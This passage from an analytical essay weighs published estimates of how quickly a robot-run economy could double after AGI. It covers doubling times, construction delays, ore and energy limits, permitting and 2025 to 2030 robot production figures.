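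That price is based on existing factories, whose owners typically recover the cost over about ten years. An industry that doubled every *T* years would have to recover it in *T* years, which multiplies the part of the robot's price that pays for factories by 10/*T*. If that part is a fifth of the price, the robot's earnings cover its cost when *T* is about 1.1 years. If it is the whole price, *T* is about 2.0 years. Forethought also estimates one to two years, then lowers this to about a year or less because AI would replace the expensive human engineers and managers.

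This method values the robot's work at today's wages, which is reasonable for the first thousand robots. But a hundred million would soon run short of tools and materials, so each would add less. Forethought gives this estimate less weight than the other. In its main text, the first doubling takes on the order of a year, while the figure at the end of its appendix is "a few years".

### Counting every industry

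Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) includes the suppliers that Forethought's first estimate leaves out. It calculates which mix of industries could reproduce itself fastest if robots did all the work with existing methods. The calculation uses American government tables from 2017 that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with data on the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out.

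Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that such an economy would double in 1.2 years if factories ran at the pace they could keep up in a national emergency, or in nine months if they never stopped. These estimates account for the cost of robots, worse ore and short building delays. Making robots and their computers ten times as expensive would slow growth only moderately, because they are a small part of what the economy would have to build. If people consumed half of the output, the economy would double every 20 months.

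Binder's result supports a doubling time of about a year much better than either of Forethought's estimates does. But it describes an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries, with far more machinery and metal production than any real one. If growth starts from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and to double again in another two.

The calculation also assumes that robots can do every job. Binder replies that a few exceptions would matter little at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limited it. But those workers would have to be able to learn the remaining task. If it were repairing chip-making machines, most would need long training first.

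A note posted with Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), includes the fair criticism that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is.

### Time to build

New factories produce nothing while they are under construction. Suppose each unit of capital makes *a* units of new capital a year, and new capital starts work after a delay of τ years. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

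*g* = *a* × e^(−*g*τ),

and the doubling time is 0.69/*g*. Doubling *a* halves the doubling time only if there is no delay:

| Delay | Doubling time if *a* = 1 | Doubling time if *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 months | 4.2 months |
| 6 months | 11.8 months | 7.3 months |
| 2 years | 19.5 months | 13.8 months |

Better management therefore helps less as construction takes longer. Binder expects robots working day and night to shorten construction, but *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lists steps they couldn't skip. Concrete has to harden, and a new chip factory needs time to raise the share of its chips that work. Even with faster construction and production methods chosen to suit robots, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

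Chips are the hardest case for an industry that doubles every year. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a reader suggested that advanced chips might be the main obstacle to this growth. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. But companies would have to start building it well in advance. If a chip factory takes three years to begin production and the rest of industry doubles every year, companies have to start building factories today for an economy eight times as large.

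### Materials, permits and reluctant owners

Ore would get worse as the economy grew. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that in an economy ten times as large, copper mines would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of metal. This would slow growth only slightly, because mining is about 1% of output and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Energy would slow growth more, because cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Binder calculates that replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

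Forethought adds that resource shortages have never capped economic growth before. That is reassuring about the long run, but past economies had decades between doublings to find substitutes and open new mines.

Permits could delay those mines however good the robots were. According to a Fox News opinion piece, American mining permits take seven to ten years, and the Resolution Copper mine in Arizona spent more than two decades in litigation before completing a land exchange in March 2026. Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion without stopping it, because the work and the profits would move to more permissive places. But mining is harder to relocate than robot manufacturing because copper deposits can't be moved, and a seven-year wait is longer than Binder allows for electricity generation to double twice.

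Business owners also have to want the robots. CUNY's *Silicon Valley Sees America's Factories as AI's Next Proving Ground* (2026) quotes Albert, whose workshop has four machinists and makes boat anchors: "I don't see robots walking around here." Small firms like this could resist robots for years, but new factories built for robots wouldn't need their agreement.

### Robot production now and in 2030

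Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how many robots companies made in 2025 and how quickly production had been growing:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Production doubled every |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

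They warn that the trend for humanoids is unreliable because it starts from a few hundred robots and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Among parts, the supply of precision gearboxes limits production most. Current output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought all of it.

Denain and Rivière assume that robots suddenly become very useful and demand surges at the end of 2027. Companies would then spend much of 2028 building factories, which takes six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West. By the end of 2030, they could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Denain and Rivière think making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Making ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

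Raising production from 16,000 a year to ten million in five years means doubling it every six and a half months. That is faster than Forethought's one-year doubling but much easier, because it covers one product, starts from almost nothing and draws on the existing economy for materials, power and workers. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion, so their forecast leaves out the speed-up from robots building robots. It also doesn't test whether a robot-run industry could double everything it depends on.

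### Speeding up and shrinking

An industrial explosion could accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Based on experience in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings and the first lasts a year, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before, so ten doublings take 4.4 years and multiply the number of robots by about a thousand.

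In the last stage, machines would become very small, because small things are quicker to build. Forethought uses animal reproduction as a guide to the maximum speed. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so it concludes that robot doubling times could fall to days or weeks. The animals show that complex things can reproduce this fast, but as Forethought acknowledges, fruit flies can't build a chip factory or follow instructions to build one. The forecast also extrapolates cost trends far beyond the observed range.

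Laboratories need far fewer robots than an industrial explosion does. The robot in the illustration handles 1.2 times as many usable runs as a technician, not counting any gain from the AI's better choices. At that rate, 100,000 robotic arms could do the work of 120,000 technicians if they had the necessary skill. Manufacturers produced about that many arms every two months in 2025.
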